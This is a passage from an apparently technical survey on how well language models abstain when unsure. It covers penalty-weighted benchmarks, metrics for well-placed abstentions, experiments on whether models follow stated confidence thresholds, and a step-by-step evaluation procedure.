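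Lei and colleagues estimated the penalties by best-worst scaling. Language models judged groups of four questions, picking the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relies on the answer. Two models judged each group, and more joined in when those two disagreed. Lei and colleagues used a statistical model to turn the choices from 18,750 groups into a score for each question, then converted the scores into penalties with a median of 2. The penalties range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1.

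A right answer or a justified abstention earns 1 point, a needless abstention loses 2, and a wrong answer loses a penalty that varies by question. One question was about the best treatment for a woman with tremors in both hands, but it did not include a diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol and lost 14.56 points, while Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer and gained 1. On a question about when evidence counts as hearsay, Sol gave the legal definition and gained 1 point, while Gemini declined and lost 2.

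The main measure, UtilityAUC, also comes from a ranking. It keeps a model's highest-ranked replies, replaces the rest with abstentions, and plots the average points per question as the number of kept replies rises from none to all. UtilityAUC is the area under this curve, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result on these questions and 1 is the best.

Unlike AURC, this measure can distinguish between errors that do different amounts of harm. Suppose the two wrong answers in the six-answer example carry penalties of 1 and 10. The AURC is 0.186 whether the more harmful error comes third or last, but the area under the points curve, before rescaling, is 0.75 higher when that error comes last.

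The table gives results for seven of the 20 models, all tested without extended thinking. Each prompt told the model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. The last row is derived from the published formulas.

| Model | UtilityAUC | Right, of answerable questions | Declined, of unanswerable questions | Answered, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 62% | 92% | 43% |
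| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | 72% | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70% | 82% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 61% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75% | 62% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.668 | 66% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 60% | 59% | 66% |
| Always abstain | at least 0.67 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered a larger share of the answerable questions than any other model in the study, 14 percentage points more than its predecessor, GPT-5. But it declined 17 points fewer of the unanswerable questions than GPT-5 did, and its UtilityAUC was slightly lower. Compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Sol did relatively well in fields where errors carried a small penalty and relatively poorly where the penalty was large.

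Switching thinking on similarly raised accuracy on answerable questions in all four models tested and made them decline fewer of the unanswerable ones. For GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest setting, accuracy rose from 61% to 77% and UtilityAUC from 0.699 to 0.732. For MiMo V2.5, accuracy rose from 60% to 74%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82% to 58%, and UtilityAUC dropped from 0.748 to 0.691. UtilityAUC barely changed for the other two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus.

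### How far to trust the UtilityBench ranking

Lei and colleagues do not report an always-abstain baseline, which would show that a score of 0.67 is no better than declining every question. A system that always abstains earns 1 point on half of the questions and loses 2 on the other half, so its area before rescaling is −0.5. The best possible area on these questions is 0.625, and the worst, with a mean penalty of 5.1, is −2.81 or lower. After rescaling, the baseline therefore scores at least 0.67, higher than both GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its true score is probably well above 0.67, because a few questions carry very large penalties that lower the worst possible area further, so more of the 20 models may fall below it.

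The main results also make little use of the ranking that UtilityAUC was designed to test. Every answer received a confidence score of 1 and every abstention a score of 0, so all of a model's answers tied. The area then depends only on the points a model gains over always abstaining, multiplied by one minus half its answer rate. This multiplier is 0.79 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Gemini would score higher even if both models gained the same number of points.

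Lei and colleagues chose these binary scores because the commercial models' internal probabilities are not available, and because asking for a model's confidence can change how it behaves. Asking five models for their confidence on a subset of 3,000 questions raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.065, far more than the 0.005 gap between GPT-5 and Sol in the main table.

The penalties are open to question too. To check the language-model judges, 25 master's and doctoral students compared 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of judgments was 0.71, and the agreement also held within individual datasets. This supports the order of the penalties but not their size. Under the statistical model, if one question's penalty is ten times another's, judges would pick it as the more harmful ten times as often as the other. So if almost all judges agreed that one error was slightly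 worse than another, the method would assign it a far larger penalty. Lei and colleagues also chose the median of 2, based on research showing that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

Declining a question that has an answer loses 2 points, which is also the median penalty for a wrong answer. Half of the questions therefore have a penalty of 2 or less. If one of these has an answer, declining loses at least as many points as answering wrongly, so a model has reason to decline only if it suspects that no answer exists. This makes the benchmark a test of spotting flawed questions more than of predicting one's own mistakes. Unanswerable questions are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in this dataset, and a smaller share of them would help models that answer more often.

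The published table has no confidence intervals, and the scores are sensitive to the prompt. Without the prompt's sentence about answering only when confident, the UtilityAUC of four models was 0.07 to 0.13 lower, and all four fell below 0.67. The broad finding that higher accuracy can come with more harmful errors is well supported by the large differences in how often models declined, but the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

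Anyone with a specific use could still adopt the method and replace the penalties. A hospital, for example, could have its own clinicians compare the questions, and could base the largest and smallest penalties on the actual consequences of errors.

### Telling well-placed abstentions from frequent ones

To find out whether a model declines the right questions, an evaluator needs to know what it would have answered. *I-CALM* uses a two-stage protocol for this. The model first answers or says "I don't know". If it declines, it must then give its best guess in the same reply. Every question now has an answer to grade, and two new figures become available:

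- **Errors withheld** is the share of all wrong answers, including wrong guesses, that the model held back at the first stage.
- **Right answers shown** is the share of all right answers that it gave at the first stage.

The summary figure *J* is the sum of the two shares minus 1. It is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and about 0 if the model abstains at random, however often it does so.

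Model B from the start of this section declined 40 questions. Suppose only five of its guesses on those questions are right. B has then withheld 35 of its 40 wrong answers and shown 55 of its 60 right ones, and *J* is 0.79. If 30 of the guesses are right, B has withheld only 10 of 15 wrong answers and shown 55 of 85 right ones, and *J* is 0.31. Coverage and selective risk are the same in both cases. But in the second case, B would be more accurate than A if it answered every question.

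The study's proposed prompt is also called *I-CALM*. It contains a scoring rule (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), a request for a confidence figure, and five principles about honesty and evidence. The table compares it with two simpler approaches on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The confidence cutoff withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence until coverage matches that of the *I-CALM* prompt.

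| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors withheld | Right answers shown | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| | Confidence cutoff | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 |
| | *I-CALM* prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission to say "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.306 |
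| | Confidence cutoff | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 0.328 |
| | *I-CALM* prompt | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission to say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| | Confidence cutoff | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 0.275 |
| | *I-CALM* prompt | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.490 |

Llama's results show why selective risk needs this check. When the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know", Llama had by far the lowest selective risk of its three results, but it declined almost every question. With the same prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers, but also more than half of its right ones.

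The study reports that its prompt improved *J* by 28.7% over the strongest alternative at the same coverage. This figure averages a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini. On the harder SimpleQA-Verified questions, the confidence cutoff again did better for GPT-5 mini, with a *J* of 0.225 against 0.108 for the prompt.

Removing the payoffs from GPT-5 mini's prompt raised coverage from 56% to 76% and lowered *J* to 0.33. Removing the request for confidence lowered coverage to 25% and *J* to 0.30. Changing the size of the payoff for abstaining had much less effect. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 points moves the answer threshold from 60% to 90%, but coverage only changed from 58.9% to 60.5%.

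*J* does not take the error penalty into account, so it cannot replace the score. At *L* = 3, GPT-5 mini earns about 3 points per 100 questions with simple permission to abstain, −16 with the confidence cutoff and −24 with the *I-CALM* prompt. The method with the lowest *J* is the best of the three for that user, because the other two release too many answers. (A stricter confidence cutoff might do better still.)

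The forced guesses also don't reliably show what a model would have answered. When a model has to guess even after declining, it may decline more often and put less effort into the guess than into a normal answer. An evaluator can test for this by asking the model a sample of the declined questions again in a separate conversation, with no option to abstain.

### A minimum set of results

A report on a model that may abstain should include at least:

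- the score at several penalties, each on its own row
- coverage and selective risk
- the always-abstain baseline, calculated separately if abstentions earn or lose points
- confidence intervals for the scores and for the differences between systems.

For models A and B, the report could look like this. Scores are in points per 100 questions, with approximate 95% intervals.

| | Model A | Model B | Always abstain |
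|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 30% (22–40%) | 8% (4–18%) | undefined |
| Score at *L* = 0 | 70 ± 9 | 55 ± 10 | 0 |
| Score at *L* = 1 | 40 ± 18 | 50 ± 12 | 0 |
| Score at *L* = 3 | −20 ± 36 | 40 ± 18 | 0 |
| Score at *L* = 9 | −200 ± 90 | 10 ± 42 | 0 |

With only 100 questions, B's 10-point lead at *L* = 1 could easily be due to chance, but its 60-point lead at *L* = 3 is too large for that. At *L* = 9, B's score is too uncertain to tell whether B does better than answering nothing. If the prompt states the penalty, the table needs separate coverage and selective risk figures for each penalty.

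Terven and colleagues report nearly all of this, and their results show why each threshold needs its own row. On NQ-Open, the learned selector beat the calibrated filter when scores were averaged over the two thresholds, but at the 85% threshold it scored −0.8 points per 100 questions against the filter's −0.2. A simple average of selective risk is also misleading. The filter's risk on TriviaQA was 23% at one threshold and 0% at the other, which averages to 11.5%, but the 0% came from only two answers. Terven and colleagues instead divided total errors by total answers, which gives 23%.

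The intervals come from the bootstrap, which draws a new set of questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between two systems on that set. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 99% of the differences form the interval. Both systems are scored on the same questions in each draw, so an unusually hard draw affects both. For systems that involve training, each draw also picks at random from the three training runs.

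This last step can matter more than the number of questions. On TriviaQA, the selector's small lead over the filter was similar in all three runs, and its interval excluded zero. In the policy-learning experiments, a reward that varied with the stated threshold beat a fixed reward by 3.6 points on average, but the differences in the three runs were +5.1, +7.5 and −1.9, and the interval of −2.2 to +8.4 included zero.

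## Testing whether a model responds to the stakes

Scores at several penalties show how well a model did at each one, but not whether the penalty changed which questions it answered. A model that always answers the same 60 questions out of 100 may do well at *L* = 3 only because answering those 60 happens to suit that penalty. It will still answer the same 60 if a hospital tells it that an error loses 20 points.

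An evaluator can test for this by asking the same questions with different stated stakes and comparing the model's decisions. Several research teams have done so since 2025. Most of the models they tested responded weakly or inconsistently, though a few clearly became more cautious.

### What following a threshold requires

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the stated threshold, *t*. For this to earn points, three conditions have to hold:

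- Abstention is available, meaning that the model treats "I don't know" as a reply it may give.
- The model compares *t* with a probability of being correct, rather than reacting to a general impression that the stakes are high.
- That probability is informative, so that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the model uses it.

An evaluator can't observe the model's probabilities directly, but can check one consequence of compliance by comparing the questions that the model answers at different thresholds. Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to its answer to a question, and suppose that *p* doesn't depend on the threshold *t* in the prompt. A compliant model answers when *p* > *t*. If the threshold rises from *t* to *t*′, every question with *p* > *t*′ also has *p* > *t*, so the model must not answer any question at *t*′ that it declined at *t*. Its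 coverage therefore must not rise as the threshold rises.

The second check is stricter. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 to three answers. It should give all three at *t* = 0.5, the last two at 0.75 and only the last at 0.9. If it gives the first two at 0.5 and only the third at 0.9, its coverage falls as it should, but it has declined its most probable answer at the lower threshold and given it at the higher one.

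Passing both checks doesn't prove compliance, because a model that answers every question, or none, also passes. A model that complies perfectly can still lose points if it is overconfident, because it compares *t* with an inflated confidence estimate. A compliant model can also fail the checks. Random variation between runs can reverse some decisions, and the stated threshold might change the model's confidence in its answers, for instance if it reasons for longer when the prompt requires 90% confidence.

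### Questions and gambles with the same payoffs

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told models how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and asked them to score as high as possible. (Wu, Liu and colleagues, who trained models to state their confidence, are a different team.) One set of questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question.

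*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* then offers the same payoffs in a pure gamble. One of four identical boxes contains a prize, and the model may open one box or none. The gamble requires no knowledge of science, and the chance of success is plainly 25%. The table gives the share of questions and gambles that each model declined, as reported in a later version of the paper.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | GPT-4o: questions | GPT-4o: gambles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: gambles | Gemini 1.5 Pro: questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro: gambles |
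|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 / 0 | 100% | 7% | 99% | 42% | 93% | 6% | 98% |
| 1 / −8 / 0 | 89% | 6% | 100% | 22% | 97% | 5% | 99% |
| 1 / −4 / 0 | 80% | 4% | 100% | 16% | 98% | 4% | 99% |
| 4 / −1 / 0 | 20% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 8 / −1 / 0 | 11% | 3% | 1% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

In the top row, a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so answering can never raise the score. The models still declined only 6–42% of the questions, compared with 93–99% of the gambles. In the bottom three rows, even a blind guess is worth making, but the models declined a few questions.

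The top row gives the clearest comparison because a right answer earns no points, so the model doesn't need to estimate its chances. In the other rows, a model may answer a question because it estimates a high chance of being right, whereas the chance in the gamble is known to be 25%. GPT-4o's scores imply that it got only about half of the top row's questions right, so justified certainty can't explain why it answered 93% of them.

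The models seem able to work out expected values but rarely do so when answering questions. Wu and colleagues read 100 replies to questions and found an expected-value calculation in only four, all done correctly. They found one in 95 of 100 replies to gambles. In one of the other 96 replies to questions, for example, the model put its confidence at 95% with a penalty of 8 points, then declined because the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. Answering would have been worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

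Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into three separate requests, a method called prompt chaining. The model first answers the question. It then receives its answer and states its confidence. Finally, it receives the answer, the confidence and the payoffs, and decides whether to submit the answer. The table shows average scores for six models, in points per 100 questions. MedQA questions come from medical licensing exams.

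| | MMLU, *L* = 8 | MedQA, *L* = 8 | GPQA, *L* = 8 | GPQA, *L* = 4 | GPQA, *L* = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −41 | −62 | −366 | −159 | 41 |
| Payoffs stated | −36 | −57 | −347 | −152 | 40 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −39 | −60 | −343 | −167 | 39 |
| Three separate prompts | 1 | −16 | −131 | −94 | 36 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating the payoffs helped a little at high stakes, and chaining helped much more. Chaining slightly reduced the score at low stakes, where the models should have answered every question but still declined some. Even with chaining, the average model did worse on GPQA and MedQA at *L* = 8 than a system that answers nothing. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did worse than such a system on GPQA, scoring −52 and −23 with chaining.

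One pair of results suggests that chaining can make a model respond sharply to the stakes. GPT-4o scored −5 on GPQA at *L* = 8 but −112 at *L* = 4. Lowering the penalty can't reduce the score of a fixed set of replies, so the model must have answered far more questions at *L* = 4. The confidence threshold for answering is 89% at *L* = 8 and 80% at *L* = 4, and many of the model's stated confidences probably lay between the two.

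### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

The three models in the gambling experiment date from 2024. RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues, tests ten models, most of them newer, over a wider range of stakes. Its penalties run from 0.1 to 100 points, which correspond to thresholds from 9% to 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose.

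The prompt may have contributed to this. It gave the points for each outcome but not the threshold, and it asked for the model's "best answer", which could discourage a model from declining. A second version told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if they were not confident enough. This version made almost no difference, but it also asked for a best answer.

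The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, so a drift in confidence can't explain the flat abstention rates. A compliant model's confidence should also stay constant. But different faults can produce the same flat abstention rates. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-Next-Thinking stated an average confidence of 94%, with a calibration error of 0.82. The threshold at *L* = 10 is 91%, so the model was often right to answer given its stated confidence, and its main fault was overconfidence. GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of only 51%, far below any of these thresholds, and usually answered anyway. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

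### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that models do use their confidence to decide whether to answer, though the results above might suggest otherwise. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they turned SimpleQA into a test with four options per question and ran it in four phases, mainly on GPT-4o.

In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options, and Kumaran and colleagues calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. In the second, it could also choose to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of 1,000 questions, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain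 at about 77% confidence.

A correlation like this doesn't show that confidence causes the decision, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's confidence directly. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model, because they needed access to its internal activity. They averaged that activity over 25 questions where the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 where it barely did. On 500 other questions, they added this difference to the model's activity to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower it. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 7.0% of questions when they raised its confidence and 66.5% when they lowered it.

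They attribute about two-thirds of this effect to a shift in confidence and about a quarter to a change in the decision rule. The experiment is good evidence that something closely tied to confidence drives abstention. But they selected the 50 questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the intervention may also have changed the model's general inclination to abstain, separate from any belief about the answer.

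In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it switched at the wrong points. The fitted model implies that it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

stated threshold ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 98,

with both in per cent. A compliant model would switch where the two are equal. GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46% when it was 80% confident, and at about 10% when it was 60% confident. It therefore declined many answers that the instruction told it to give. As Moon points out, it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so at that threshold a compliant model would have answered every question.

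In the same equation, the coefficient on confidence was 1.05 for DeepSeek's model, 1.49 for Qwen 80B and 0.66 for Gemma. All three used confidence but weighted it differently relative to the threshold.

These results show what models can do with a suitable prompt, but they may overstate how models usually behave. The prompt used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

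### The effect of naming "I abstain"

If a paraphrase can make a model abstain, a high abstention rate may reflect the wording more than the stakes. Moon's experiment, published in November 2026, separates the effects of wording and stakes. It tested 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), taken from three stages of their training, on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

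The basic prompt used the rule from Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* experiment, which states the threshold and the credit for abstaining. A second prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon asked the same 500 questions with and without this line, at several thresholds and with no threshold. The table gives the average abstention rate for the 12 versions, and individual rates for two of the released models and four of the eight additional models that Moon tested.

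| | No line, no threshold | No line, *t* = 0.5 | No line, *t* = 0.9 | With line, no threshold | With line, *t* = 0.5 | With line, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 53% | 59% | 53% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
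| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 37% | 90% | 97% | 98% |

At *t* = 0.75, adding the line raised the average abstention rate across the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average rate by 0.8 percentage points. Rates above 90% have little room to rise, but Phi-4's rate had plenty of room and rose by less than 3 points.

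Without the line, average abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, which fails the coverage check. In the question-by-question check, the models made inconsistent decisions across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the released OLMo 3 did so on 40%.

With the line, the decisions were much more consistent, and compliance is harder to rule out. A model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should decline them at every threshold in the table. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at *t* = 0.5, and when forced to answer those 483 it was right only 32% of the time. The flat abstention rate is a failure only when compared with the results of better estimates. Moon produced better estimates by recalibrating P(True), the model's own assessment of whether its answer is true. By those estimates, an average of 46% of the questions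 were worth answering at *t* = 0.5, and 71% of those answers were right.

Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At *t* = 0.75, the average abstention rate was 24% when the prompt stated the rule as a point penalty, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the threshold. It was 55% when the prompt permitted "I don't know" without giving a threshold. Asking for a short reply reduced abstention to 9%, so the line about "I abstain" probably works because it names the reply, not because it demands brevity.

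Moon also tested whether the model compares the threshold with a probability, which is the second condition. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the chance that the answer was correct, repeated the rule and asked whether to give the answer. If the stated chance is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at *t* = 0.5 and withholds it at *t* = 0.9. Moon's measure of responsiveness is 1 for a model that always switches when it should and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt contained no real question, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models handle a pure gamble better than a gamble on their own answers.

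Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better when they were given the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But when they had to judge their own answers, neither changed its abstention rate by more than a few points, as the table shows. Evidently, a model that can apply a threshold won't necessarily apply it to its own confidence unprompted.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

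If a model doesn't apply the threshold itself, an external filter can apply it to the model's confidence score. Coverage then cannot rise as *t* increases.

Wang and colleagues tried this with the confidence that the models stated in RiskEval. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, it raised every model's score, but all ten models still scored below zero. With each score divided by 1 + *L*, GPT-5 mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. GPT-5 nano improved the most, from −0.69 to −0.004, but its stated confidence was so low that the filter probably withheld nearly all its answers.

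Moon compared an outside threshold on recalibrated P(True) with the prompt that names "I abstain". Scores are in points per 100 questions on the error-penalty scale, averaged over the 12 versions.

| *t* | *L* | Coverage: prompt | Coverage: outside threshold | Score: prompt | Score: outside threshold | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 | 13 (10 to 16) |
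| 0.75 | 3 | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 | 2 (−2 to 4) |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 | 6 (1 to 11) |

The outside threshold was clearly better at *t* = 0.5, mainly because it released more answers. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, choosing them by P(True) gave no clear improvement in accuracy. A perfect selector, which released every right answer and no wrong ones, would have scored about 47 at each threshold.

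These results make the outside threshold look better than it would on unfamiliar questions, because Moon recalibrated P(True) with labelled answers from the same set of questions. When the labels came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, the outside threshold released too many answers. At *t* = 0.75 it scored about −26 points per 100 questions, roughly 28 below the prompt that names "I abstain". With labels from PopQA and test questions from TriviaQA, it seemed too cautious but still beat the prompt by about 21 points at *t* = 0.5. Changing the dataset affected only where the cutoff fell.

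### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon next tried to train the released OLMo 3 7B to make these decisions itself. The training examples stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 and showed the model answering when its recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold and saying "I don't know" otherwise. A second attempt used thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows coverage on 1,000 test questions.

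| Threshold in the prompt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| Outside threshold | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The first model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, so it had not learned what the threshold meant. The second model's coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, and its decisions were inconsistent on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first. It also beat the always-abstain baseline at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training. But it failed a stricter test that Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the rule behind its training examples closely enough. The second model came from a single training run, which used 50% more examples as well as more thresholds.

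Both models had learned to respond to particular words. At *t* = 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the second model's coverage from about 5% to 93%. When the prompt stated the stakes as penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points instead of thresholds, the second model answered 39%, 40% and 43% of the questions, so it became slightly less cautious as the penalty grew.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to state a calibrated confidence, so that an outside rule could compare it with *t*. Two of the three models replied "29%" to almost every question. Qwen2.5-7B responded better to both kinds of training, though Moon ran each only once. After training on two thresholds, it scored about 9 points per 100 questions at *t* = 0.75, up from −5. These failures therefore seem to depend on the model and the training method. He et al. used reinforcement learning with a wide range of thresholds and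 produced a model that grew more cautious as the stated threshold rose.

### Why some models respond and others don't

The frontier models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as *t* rose, according to Moon. How can this be squared with the other results?

| Study | Models | How the prompt stated the stakes | Questions | Abstention as the stakes rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Short factual answers | Rose |
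| Moon | Open models, 3–32 billion parameters | The same rule | Short factual answers | Hardly changed, or fell |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen 80B, Gemma 3 27B | Threshold | Facts, four options | Rose, but with switches at the wrong points |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Points for each outcome | Science, four options | Rose clearly for Claude, slightly for the others |
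| Wang and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Points for each outcome | Hard academic questions, science, school mathematics | Hardly changed |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same wording and similar questions. Moon also ran four of the small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. The difference therefore probably comes from the models. Size may explain it, but frontier models are also trained differently and may reason before they answer. Moon's 32-billion-parameter models responded to the stakes no more than the small ones did when judging their own answers. Moon's reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of questions at 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, but with only 100 questions this could be chance.

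The wording of the stakes probably matters as well. GPT-4o, which appears in two rows, became much more cautious when Kumaran and colleagues stated a threshold but hardly changed when Wu and colleagues stated points. A model given a penalty has to convert it into a threshold before it can use its confidence, and Wu and colleagues found that models rarely do this. The *I-CALM* result for GPT-5 mini also fits, since quadrupling the credit for abstaining barely changed the model's coverage. But the two GPT-4o experiments used different questions, and one asked for reasoning while the other allowed only a single number. In Moon's small models, stating the rule as points made little difference.

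The type of question seems less important, at least in RiskEval, where the same models and wording gave flat abstention rates on all three sets. How the prompt offers abstention can change the rate greatly, as Moon's added line shows. Kumaran and colleagues described abstaining as seeking advice from an "oracle", which may be more inviting than refusing to answer.

None of these studies gave the same frontier model a threshold in one prompt and an equivalent penalty in another, with everything else unchanged. Moon's added line is also untested on frontier models, and it could flatten their response to the stakes too.

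The published scores aren't enough to tell how strongly the frontier models responded to the stakes. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored −5 points per 100 questions at *t* = 0.75 and −150 at 0.9. A model that gave identical replies at both thresholds, with 67.5% right and about 24% wrong, would have got the same scores. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so current ones may respond differently.

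### A procedure for testing a model

1. Choose at least 400 questions with known answers, preferably from the intended application, and at least three thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Follow the earlier grading checklist, with particular care over what counts as an abstention. For one of Moon's models, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and a simple search for phrases such as "I don't know" counted 1%.

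2. Ask every question with no option to abstain, then ask the model how likely each answer is to be right. The share of answers above each threshold is the coverage to expect from a compliant model. If 70% of the answers have a confidence above 0.5 and 30% above 0.9, coverage should fall by about 40 points. If nearly all are above 0.95, flat coverage is no evidence against compliance.

3. Ask the questions again in new conversations, changing only the threshold. Do this once with the rule alone and once with a line that names the abstention reply. Add a version that permits abstention but states no threshold, to measure the effect of permission by itself.

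4. Run one of these prompts twice, to see how many decisions change by chance.

5. Compare the lowest and highest thresholds question by question. Suppose the model answers 240 of 400 questions at 0.5 and 160 at 0.9. It has dropped 100 of the original answers and added 20 that it had declined before. Coverage has fallen by 20 points, give or take 5. If only 8 questions changed from declined to answered when the same prompt ran twice, the 20 reversals are more than chance would suggest.

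6. Include two payoffs for which the best decision doesn't depend on confidence. If a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, the model should decline everything. If errors are free, it should answer everything. Then supply a probability for each answer, as Moon did, and see whether the model switches at *t*.

7. State the same stakes as a penalty, and add an irrelevant instruction such as a request for brevity. Coverage should stay roughly the same.

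8. Recalibrate the confidence scores on separate labelled questions and apply each threshold outside the model. Report the result next to the score for the model's own decisions and the always-abstain baseline.

The pattern of results suggests where the problem lies:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely abstains until the prompt names the reply | It doesn't treat abstention as available | Name the reply in the product's instructions |
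| Naming the reply raises abstention, but the threshold has no effect | The model responds to the wording, or its confidence lies almost entirely on one side of the thresholds | Compare its coverage with the prediction from step 2 |
| The model applies *t* to a supplied probability but not to its own answers | It doesn't bring its confidence into the decision | Ask for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate prompts |
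| Coverage falls as *t* rises, but the score is below zero | The model is overconfident or switches at the wrong point | Recalibrate, and apply *t* outside the model |
| An irrelevant instruction changes coverage sharply | The model has learned a response to particular words | Apply *t* outside the model, and retest whenever the prompt changes |

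## What longer reasoning does to selective answering

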